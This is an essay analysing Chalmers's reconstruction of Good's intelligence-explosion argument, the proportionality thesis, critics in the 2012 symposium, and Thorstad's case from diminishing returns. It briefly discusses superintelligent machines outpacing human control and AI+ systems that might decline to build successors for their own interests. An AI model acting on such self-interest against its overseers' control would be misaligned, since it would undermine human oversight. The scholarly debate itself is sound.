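Chalmers's classification does not quite match Yudkowsky's. Chalmers's loose sense combines Kurzweil's accelerating change with Vinge's unpredictability, and his strict sense corresponds to none of Yudkowsky's schools. Chalmers first understood the word "singularity" in something closer to the strict sense. He recalls that in 1997 he was fascinated by the idea of all human history converging on a single point, and that he took this idea to be crucial to the singularity. He was "a little disappointed" to see it recede, although his own definition contributed to that.

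Good's passage contains neither "singularity" nor "recursive", but anyone who used "singularity" in Chalmers's sense was now talking about Good's argument. People around the paper quickly adopted this usage. In *Introduction*, which opens the journal's later symposium on the paper, Awret writes that Good "predicted the coming of a technological singularity" and then quotes the same six steps.

### An argument the universities had missed

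Chalmers also says that academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have shown less interest in the singularity than one might expect. His first example is Good's article, which was neglected although Good was "an eminent academic". Later discussion took place mostly in internet forums, popular books and media, and workshops that the Institute organized. Chalmers suggests that the "highly speculative flavor" of the idea put academics off, and he thinks this is a shame.

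Chalmers's own footnote of exceptions qualifies this account. It lists work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec, as well as symposia that Hofstadter organized at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. The earliest item is Moravec's 1988 book, though Solomonoff's 1985 article, which Chalmers discusses but does not list, is earlier. The footnote is therefore more consistent with near silence in the two decades after Good than in the years just before Chalmers wrote. It also covers the subject in general, and a scholar could write about superintelligent machines without having read Good, as Chalmers's own history suggests.

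Chalmers had come across the word "singularity" on a website, and the academics he was writing for might well have dismissed an argument that came from one. In the paper he could tell them instead that Good, a distinguished statistician, had published it in 1965 and that their own predecessors had overlooked it.

Chalmers acknowledges that other people, mostly outside universities, had discussed his main themes many times. He aimed to analyze these themes philosophically, "exploring and perhaps strengthening" their foundations, and to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He argues that even a small chance of a singularity would justify the effort, because the event could end disease and poverty or end the human race. A singularity also raises old questions about value, consciousness and personal identity, which readers of a consciousness journal already cared about.

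Chalmers did not promise knockdown arguments. But he thought one could reason about speculative outcomes with some rigor by setting out the premises one at a time. Opponents could then see exactly what they would have to deny and what would follow from denying it.

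## How Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as numbered premises

Starting in the second section of his 2010 paper, Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence, writes Good's argument as numbered premises and defends each one separately.

### Three levels and three premises

Chalmers defines the levels as follows:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
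- AI++, or superintelligence, is far more intelligent than any human. He suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers seems to have left the levels vague when he gave the argument as a talk. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard one version, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" any of the three labels, and called this "a pretty grave sin" in a philosophy talk. The published definitions answer most of the complaint, although the comparison with a mouse gives only a rough idea of the distance in intelligence and no way to measure it.

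With these labels the argument takes four lines:

1. Before long, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. Soon after AI exists, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. Soon after AI+ exists, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to all four lines and gives the time phrases rough values. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it still means within a few centuries.

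These deadlines allowed centuries, which made the premises much easier to accept. The earlier forecasts Chalmers lists were much shorter. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolated computer hardware, because he thought the hard part was finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

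A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research might be one. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, "absent defeaters, there will be a singularity" would be almost empty. A lack of capacity doesn't count as a defeater, so if nobody could ever build a machine more intelligent than a person, a premise would be false instead.

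The border between defeaters and missing capacities is unclear when resources run short. Chalmers says in a footnote that resource limits could be classed as either, and that the choice won't matter much for his purposes. It does matter to a reader who wants to know whether superintelligence will arrive. Suppose each better machine needs ten times as many chips as the last, and the chips run out early. The argument survives if the shortage counts as a defeater, but the amplification premise is false if it counts as a missing capacity. There is no AI++ in either case, so the qualification about defeaters can save the argument without making superintelligence any more likely.

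### Reasons to expect AI

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine because, like every other organ, it consists of parts that interact according to laws, and that before long we will have the capacity to emulate it. The emulation needs only enough detail to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Such an emulation would be AI, so he concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

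Good considered this route in 1965. He estimated that a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a man, at ten dollars each, which was several hundred times what he thought anyone would provide. In Chalmers's terms, Good believed people might have the capacity but expected a defeater.

The emulation argument conflicts with the views of J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued, for different reasons, that no ordinary computer could match human thought. Chalmers thinks they were wrong, but he also replies that his argument does not require an ordinary computer. If, as Penrose thought, the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, engineers might still use the same processes in an artificial system.

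John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical affects how the brain works and that engineers could not reproduce it. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this form.

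In his later reply to commentators, Chalmers gives "seat-of-the-pants" estimates for emulation that put "within centuries" at about three. He thinks we will probably be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change by the end of this century. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

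His other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. An opponent could say that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously, but after the commentators pressed him, he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

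### From AI to AI+

Chalmers bases his argument for the extension premise on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If engineers create AI by such a method, they will soon be able to extend it, and the extended method will produce AI+. Most of this is true by definition, so the only real question is whether engineers will reach AI by an extendible method.

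Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible. People create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conceiving them would not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same problem, as Chalmers had said in New York. His main support for the equivalence premise, brain emulation, therefore does not directly support the extension premise.

Chalmers answers that emulated brains could run on fast hardware or work together in large clusters, and might find an extendible method much sooner than we would. Engineers could also alter the emulations, or study them to learn how thinking works. This seems plausible, but it is a further step, and the argument depends on it more once emulation becomes the main reason to expect AI.

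Chalmers expects the other routes to be extendible. Engineers could improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer, or run simulated evolution with better rules. An AI written by hand would probably be improvable, "like almost every program that has yet been written". This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because programmers often improve a program by making it faster or fixing its bugs, and neither makes it more intelligent in Chalmers's sense.

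An opponent could also say that humans are already as intelligent as any system can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at our own level. Chalmers finds both suggestions implausible, because it would be a coincidence if the limit were exactly where we are. Good had needed the same step from human-level to superior machines, but had only guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as an ordinary one, whereas Chalmers gives a reason for the step without estimating the cost.

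Chalmers also allows for people who enhance their own brains. He fixes the human baseline at present-day standards and counts people with brain implants as partly artificial, so they would be AI+ if they were intelligent enough. His argument therefore covers the brain-computer interfaces in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. But he suspects that a biological core would limit the speed and design of such minds, so that enhancement would be "at best a first stage" of an explosion.

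### The sequence of machines

Chalmers argues for the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. An induction proves that something is true of every number in a series by proving that it is true of the first and that, if it is true of any number, it is true of the next.

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). Chalmers calls one system "significantly more intelligent" than another if the difference is at least δ. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and so on up the series. The argument runs like this:

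1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁, by definition.
2. AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀, also by definition.
3. A system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could.
4. AI₀ created AI₁, so the best system that AI₀ could create is at least as intelligent as AI₁.
5. So AI₁ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. Absent defeaters it will, and that system is AI₂.
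6. The same reasoning takes us from AI₂ to AI₃, and from each machine to the next.
7. After enough increases of δ, there is AI++.

The argument depends on δ having a fixed size. In the Slashdot reader's series, which goes 60, 80, 90 and so on toward 100, δ is 20. By step 3, the machine at 80 should be able to create something at least 20 above the best its designer could create, which is 100 or more. It can create only a 90, so the series breaks step 3 at once. Chalmers later pointed this out to Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of shrinking steps would reach a limit.

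The induction does not require the machines to keep using one method. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods. Good expected this too. On the first page of his article, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Step 2 has a problem, though, because Chalmers treats AI₀, the creator of the first AI+, as a single system, when the creator would probably be a large community of researchers. Hanson's point about tool building then applies, because a machine could count as AI+ without being a better designer than the whole community. Chalmers could choose as AI₁ a later machine that does exceed the whole community, but the extension premise does not guarantee that such a machine will exist. Salamon's point about copying the machine may be the better answer.

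### The proportionality thesis

Step 3 assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis. He describes it as the "most crucial assumption" in the argument and suggests that denying it may be the most promising way to resist the argument. Good also needed something like it to get from one better machine to an intelligence explosion.

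A worked example shows how much depends on the thesis. Chalmers suggests measuring δ as a ratio and treating AI++ as, say, 100 times human intelligence. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then the 48th generation is about 97 times as intelligent as people and the 49th is about 107 times. If the gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never get beyond about 1.21 times human intelligence, however many generations there are. Other patterns fall between these two:

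| Gain in each generation | Result, with human intelligence as 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | Passes 100 at the 49th generation |
| 1% every time | Passes 100 at the 463rd generation |
| 10%, then each gain 2% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6%…) | Passes 100 at about the 144th generation and levels off near 130 |
| 10%, then each gain 3% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.7%, 9.4%…) | Levels off near 26 |
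| 10%, then each gain half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5%…) | Levels off near 1.21 |

The thesis is therefore stronger than Chalmers needs, since the gains can shrink slightly and the machines still reach 100. They become superintelligent by his measure if each gain is 2% smaller than the one before, but not if each is 3% smaller. Nobody knows which row of the table real machines would follow. Yudkowsky later wrote a report on such returns, and Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's case depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

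Chalmers relaxes the thesis in two ways. It has to hold only for some class of systems in which each member can create a better one and we can create the first. It also has to hold for only a limited number of generations. He suggests that 100 might be enough, in which case the gains would have to average about 4.7%.

The amplification premise also allows only decades to get from AI+ to AI++. If a generation takes a year, gains of 10% per generation produce AI++ in 49 years, but gains of 1% take 463 years. Chalmers therefore adds a premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than our brains and so complete each step more quickly than we completed ours. The speed explosion helps the argument here, but Chalmers keeps it out of the induction by stipulating that a machine does not become more intelligent merely by running faster. He also mentions a "population explosion", his name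 for the rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers that Solomonoff had discussed.

Percentages also depend on the scale. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last on one scale, the same machines could go up by one point each time on a logarithmic scale. A machine at 10 would then create one at 11, a gain of 10%, and a machine at 100 would create one at 101, a gain of only 1%. The proportionality thesis is therefore false on the second scale. Chalmers admits that almost any measure on which the argument works has a rescaled version on which it fails. He restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing people with one another and with animals, and it is hard to see how we could use them to judge whether one machine far beyond us is 10% or 1% more intelligent than another.

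In his reply, Chalmers retells another test of Good's reasoning, which came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to train the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not have pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains. A defender of Good's argument can reply that designing AI differs from teaching in all these respects, but then the argument's form is not enough, and the defender has to show that the proportionality thesis holds for AI design.

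### An explosion without "intelligence"

So far the argument has assumed that intelligence is a single thing that one system can have more of than another. Many psychologists believe in such a general factor, called *g*, while critics such as the statistician Cosma Shalizi regard it as a statistical artifact. Even if people have general intelligence, it might not make sense to rank machines by it. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, G and H.

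G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more of it are also better, by at least the same proportion, at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity we care about that goes up when G does. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H. As an example, Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning.

The formal version gives every system *x* a positive score, G(*x*), and a second score, G′(*x*), which is the highest G of any system that *x* is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, on two conditions:

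- G′(us) > G(us), so we can create a system with more G than we have.
- If *a* and *b* are both systems in the line that starts from us, and *a* has more G than *b*, then G′(*a*)/G′(*b*) is at least G(*a*)/G(*b*).

For example, suppose that people score 100 for programming and that the best system we can create scores 110. The ratio δ is then 1.1. By the second condition, that system can create one that scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121, which can in turn create one that scores at least 133.1. Absent defeaters, the scores keep rising without limit.

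H may increase much more slowly than G. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G is enough to guarantee it. He imagines a case in which a system needs 1,000 times as much G to have 100 times as much H. If G grew 10% per generation, it would pass 100 times our level at the 49th generation, as before, and H would do so at the 73rd.

A capacity that does not amplify itself can also explode if it depends on one that does. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. He adds that better designers might not be happier themselves, only better at creating happy systems. If they chose to create such systems, there would still be an explosion of happiness.

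In these terms, the explosion of science that Good predicted in 1962 is an explosion in H, and the explosion of intelligence in his 1965 passage is one in G. Good never asked how closely the two were connected, but an editorial note at the end of his 1962 essay raises the question. It says that some scientific problems, with psychical research as its example, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

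Replacing intelligence with G answers the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but it doesn't prove the proportionality thesis, which remains part of the second condition. We would still need to know, for example, whether a system that is 10% better at programming can write a system that is 10% better again. A narrow G such as programming might be easier to measure than intelligence. But the narrower G is, the less reason we have to expect that increasing it will also increase the capacities we care about.

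### Chalmers's three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers condenses his analysis into the formula "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Any of the three could fail, so he discusses three kinds of obstacle.

Chalmers considers three structural obstacles, which would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might be near the upper limit of intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. We might be unable to create anything more intelligent than ourselves, but he thinks his arguments for AI and AI+ give some reason to believe we can. Or the gains in intelligence might diminish with each generation, which he considers perhaps the most serious of the three.

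Chalmers replies to the worry about diminishing gains that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, so the next increase might be much larger than 10%. He points out that the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is fairly weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, because Turing had years of mathematical training and other people's work to build on, and no computer he designed was more intelligent than he was. The comparison gives us reason to think that slightly abler people invent much better things, but much less reason to think that an abler machine could create a successor that is abler by the same proportion.

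Chalmers also considers the worry that small improvements might lead to a dead end, a design that no small change improves even though very different designs would be better. He expects this to be less of a problem because minds can vary in so many ways, and because a designer, unlike evolution, can leap to a distant design instead of improving the present one a little at a time.

If the gains did diminish, Chalmers thinks a modest increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would still have some of the same effects. In his reply he imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, or about 158 million seconds. He says such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. This is a sensible fallback for someone worried about the effects of AI, but it amounts to accepting speed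 as a substitute for intelligence after he had stipulated that speed alone does not count.

Correlation obstacles would arise if some capacity exploded but had little effect on the others. Programs might become ever better at programming, for example, without getting better at science, war or making peace. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly such capacities are connected. He suspects that enough of them are correlated to make any explosion interesting.

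Manifestation obstacles are defeaters, which stop systems from doing what they are able to do. Some are situational, such as wars, accidents and shortages. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of energy or some other resource, but he thinks there is probably enough energy for many generations of AI+, and that such systems would find more. Others are motivational. People might not want to create AI+, or try to stop anyone from creating it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, because we designed them that way or because they realized it was not in their interests.

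When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they considered whether the American government might try to prevent AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Someone who expects a singularity could also argue that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create better ones would be enough to cause one. Chalmers agrees that this may be right if that system comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems might control it.

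Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious of the three kinds, and motivational defeaters the most likely. But he doesn't think it is obvious that there will be any defeaters, and he concludes that we should take the singularity very seriously. In the reply he puts more weight on structural obstacles. He writes that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on what kinds of intelligence are possible, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions had focused on them. The two judgments are compatible, because the truth of the amplification premise depends mainly on the thesis, while the actual arrival of superintelligence also depends on the defeaters.

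### Which changes strengthen Good's argument and which change its subject

Chalmers rightly calls his case for the amplification premise "essentially the argument from I. J. Good". He strengthened it by making some of Good's assumptions explicit and weakening others. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will follow absent defeaters. He also brings the reluctant machine into the argument itself, as a motivational defeater.

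Good's ultraintelligent machine is much closer to AI++ than to AI+, so his passage starts roughly where Chalmers's numbered argument ends. Because Chalmers starts lower, he needs the proportionality thesis from the first step. Good had also started lower in earlier versions, with a machine that was "good enough" in 1959 and one that had the potential of the baby Newton in 1962.

Chalmers remarks that the series could in principle start even with a system far below human level, if that system could improve itself or design better systems. He cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", which then existed only in theory. Chalmers presents this as an alternative to the main argument, and it is close to the self-improving AI that the Institute's writers had attributed to Good.

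The equivalence and extension premises do change what the argument is about. In his passage, Good reasons about what would happen if there were an ultraintelligent machine. He addresses whether anyone will build one separately, in his conclusions, where he calls it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Chalmers combines the two questions into one argument and concludes that there will be AI++. Someone who thinks that nobody will ever create human-level AI, by brain emulation or any other means, has a reason to reject the equivalence premise but not Good's seven steps.

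Chalmers's conclusion is also no longer about an explosion. It would be true even if human engineers reached AI++ within centuries by slowly improving machines themselves, with no machine ever designing another. He uses the explosion only to defend the amplification premise, as a reason to expect superintelligence.

The change of dates makes the argument safer and harder to check. Good's forecast had already failed by the time Chalmers wrote, but this did not affect the seven steps, which contain no dates. Chalmers put a deadline in the premises themselves, but it is so distant that none of his first readers would live to see it pass.

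Chalmers's numbered premises leave out two parts of Good's passage. One is the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make. The other is the condition about keeping the machine under control, which Chalmers also left out of his quotation, though he discusses how to constrain such machines later in the paper.

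## The 2012 journal symposium on Chalmers's paper

Chalmers numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected his conclusion would have to say which one was wrong. The 26 contributions on his paper that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2012 let him see whether critics would do so. Awret, the guest editor, traces the project to one of the "end of consciousness" parties that closed the Tucson conference in April 2010. Chalmers had given a plenary talk there, and the two men agreed that it would suit a special issue. The commentaries filled two. Early plans had included the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland, but neither contributed.

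The 28 authors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist and a psychiatrist. Three of them, Carl Shulman and the AI researchers Drew McDermott and Marcus Hutter, had commented on the paper before the journal published it. In his reply, later in the same volume, Chalmers sorted the articles by attitude. He counted about four by writers who expected a singularity, eleven or so by sympathetic writers, three by mild skeptics and about seven by wholehearted skeptics.

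Chalmers called his numbering "partially successful", because only three of the seven skeptics engaged his arguments in detail. Three of the others worried that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. He replied that his argument does not depend on what intelligence consists of. He said it still works with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", and that engineers can give a machine a body and a culture if it needs them.

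Two contributors thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

### McDermott and the limits of computation

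McDermott aimed much of his commentary at the extension premise, which relies on extendible methods to get from AI to AI+. According to Awret, McDermott doubted that programming by hand, machine learning or artificial evolution was extendible. He also thought better hardware was not guaranteed, because breakthroughs come unpredictably and in jumps. The journal printed a faulty draft of the commentary after a misunderstanding between McDermott and the editors, so he posted a corrected version on his website.

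In a second text, *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) holds that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense "unless P = NP". P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody has proved that the classes differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

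This could matter for an intelligence explosion. Suppose, for example, that designing a better machine means finding the right combination of *n* yes-or-no choices, and that no method is much faster than trying every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more choices in the same time. If design is like this, huge improvements in a machine would lead to only very small improvements in its successor.

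Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, answered McDermott in a chapter they published the same year. They agreed that P probably differs from NP, but denied that this counts against an intelligence explosion, because a machine only needs to vastly outperform people, who cannot solve the hard cases of NP problems quickly either. They left the rest of McDermott's commentary to Chalmers. One of the two later reported that McDermott had read their answer and agreed with it.

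Chalmers replied that McDermott had mistaken the role of extendible methods. They are needed only to get from AI to AI+, he said, and a small, finite improvement is enough for that step. From AI+ onward, he expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods. This is a fair answer to the theorem, but the difficulty then lies in the proportionality thesis, since the machines' ability must grow fast enough to keep up with an increasingly hard problem.

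The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord also argued from the theory of computation. An ordinary computing machine, or Turing machine, can never create a machine that computes more than Turing machines can, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that AI++ need not compute more than Turing machines can. If people are Turing machines, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, so Turing machines can differ very widely in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that range.

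Both critics found a limit on what machines can do, and Chalmers answered both that people may be far below it. He conceded that he had no "knockdown argument" that AI++ is possible. McDermott had agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if the two were even close, because evolution had explored so little of the space of possible programs. McDermott accepted that there could be hundreds of machines somewhat more intelligent than us, so Chalmers still had to defend the claim that machines could be as far above us as we are above mice.

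### Hutter on speed and the top of the scale

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper but complained that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the question of what intelligence is. Chalmers argued that many capacities correlate with something like intelligence and that these capacities might explode. Hutter thought this left open what an intelligence explosion would consist of and whether anyone would notice it.

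Marcus Hutter imagined a society of software people who live in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. If everything in that world speeds up at the same rate, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but eventually their recording equipment falls too far behind. The activity they see may even look like noise, since data compressed as far as possible cannot be told apart from random data. Speed could therefore explode without either group observing an explosion of intelligence.

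Chalmers thought that both groups would probably notice something. The speedup would be uneven, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with slower processes, and new algorithms would make a difference in kind. He accepted that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. He proposed distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms, then stipulating which of them counts as an increase in "intelligence".

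That concession makes it harder to use speed as a substitute for intelligence, as Chalmers did when he imagined a being that repeats the Manhattan Project in a second. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes a later objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Chalmers's being, unlike the dog, starts with hundreds of geniuses, so it could do a great deal. But it might still be unable to think of anything those geniuses could not have thought of given enough time.

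Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives an agent a score between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run but that better and better machines could approach.

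Hutter used chess to illustrate how such a ceiling affects an explosion. Perfect play exists, although no practical computer can find it by searching every line to the end. Suppose a program's intelligence at chess, *I*, rises steadily and reaches 1, or perfect play, in a year. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same program scores 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The score becomes infinite at the end of the year, although the program has only become perfect at chess. Hutter thought the first scale more plausible, because a program at 1 is not infinitely more intelligent than one at 0.001.

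This example is a stronger objection to the proportionality thesis than a logarithmic scale is. From 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, each program is ten times as good as the last on the second scale. On the first, the gains are 10% and then less than 1%, and no later program can be more than about 0.1% better than the third. Chalmers wanted to restrict his argument to measures that fit our intuitions, but in chess Hutter's intuition favored the first scale, on which the argument fails. Hutter did not conclude that intelligence cannot explode, because the real world is vastly richer than chess and he doubted that people are near the top of the scale, though he could not rule that out. Chalmers's reply does not discuss the chess example.

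Dennett objected briefly that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centered on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

Good's definition avoids part of this trouble. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above every person however one weighs chess against poetry or physics. A common scale is needed only to say how much one machine exceeds another. Chalmers needed one because he measured each generation against a fixed difference δ, which does not appear in Good's paragraph.

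### Aleksander, Hanson and the restated thesis

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander seems to have come closer than any other commentator to discussing the proportionality thesis. According to Awret, he argued that designing a machine that can design machines as well as we do is much harder than Chalmers imagines and that, contrary to the thesis, greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design.

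Aleksander also argues that present AI is far from human level and that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design something better. Chalmers replies that the first point may count against human-level AI within years or decades but hardly against it within centuries. On the second, he says that engineers could copy a brain without much theory and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy, or use machine learning and simulated evolution, which need not follow the human route.

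Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about small teams in 2008, accepted all three premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak. He thought that rising IQ scores, which have gained about three points per decade on average (the Flynn effect), together with cultural and economic growth, would eventually produce AI++ without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that three points per decade gives only 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best, and that Hanson had given no argument that culture would grow fast enough to produce AI++ within centuries.

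Hanson had nonetheless found a weakness in Chalmers's argument, since its conclusion could come true without any machine designing another. Awret reports that Hanson preferred to extrapolate from economic history rather than rely on "Good's recursive argument", and that he wanted to track what groups can do instead of the intelligence of single systems.

Chalmers restated the proportionality thesis in his reply to McDermott. In the 2010 paper, the thesis was that increases in intelligence "always" bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the reply, he dropped "always" and restricted the thesis to systems of a certain class, stating that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

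It is also less clear than Chalmers's paper about the size of each increase. Chalmers had suggested treating δ as a ratio, but "an increase of δ" could equally mean a fixed amount. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, the series passes 100 times human intelligence at the 49th generation. If each machine instead exceeds the last by a tenth of human intelligence, that takes about 990 generations. Only the first series looks much like an explosion, though both rise forever, as the induction requires.

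Chalmers also explains in a footnote that he now defines the singularity in terms of "systems" instead of "machines", to include people who enhance themselves. Good had written only of machines.

### Good's paragraph or Chalmers's premises

Awret printed Good's paragraph at the head of his introduction, but he arranged the discussion of the commentaries by the parts of Chalmers's paper, starting with the three numbered premises. The objections were also aimed at Chalmers's paper. Nothing in Good's passage corresponds to Chalmers's term "extendible method," because Good starts with a machine that is already ultraintelligent, so McDermott's theorem could be true without contradicting any of Good's seven steps. Bringsjord likewise argued that one of Chalmers's premises must be false. Hutter cites Good's article for the phrase "intelligence explosion" and in a list of early thinkers on the subject,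 but he takes his list of obstacles from Chalmers and adopts most of Chalmers's conclusions without arguing for them again.

In his reply, Chalmers names Good once, to introduce the Berkeley teacher's parody about a "teaching explosion", and leaves him out of the bibliography. These writers quoted or cited Good as the source of the idea and used Chalmers's premises to argue about it. The symposium doesn't show how widespread this practice was, because the journal had asked people to comment on Chalmers's paper.

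Whoever wrote a set of undated lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame had probably met Good's words through Chalmers. The slides quote the passage without the control condition, date it to 1957 and call its author "LJ Good". They also explain the idea as what "Chalmers calls 'the intelligence explosion'", although the phrase is in the paragraph they quote.

Some defenders of an explosion did go back to Good. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, draws on "Good's usage". It summarizes his point as the claim that a human-level machine would probably explode into a much more capable one in a short time. But Good's paragraph starts above human level and doesn't specify how long the explosion would take, so even this essay's argument is closer to the later versions than to Good's.

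### Thorstad's case from diminishing returns

In a 2022 working paper, the philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on the question that Chalmers thought his commentators had neglected. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that their intelligence will then grow fast enough, for long enough, to far exceed that of humans.

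He gives five reasons. One concerns the burden of proof: a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence. The others are about growth:

- Good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once someone has caught the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
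- One slow part can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits intervene. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them produces heat that is hard to remove.
- Performance rises more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and modeling oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains.

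Thorstad also warns against extending a curve too far. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

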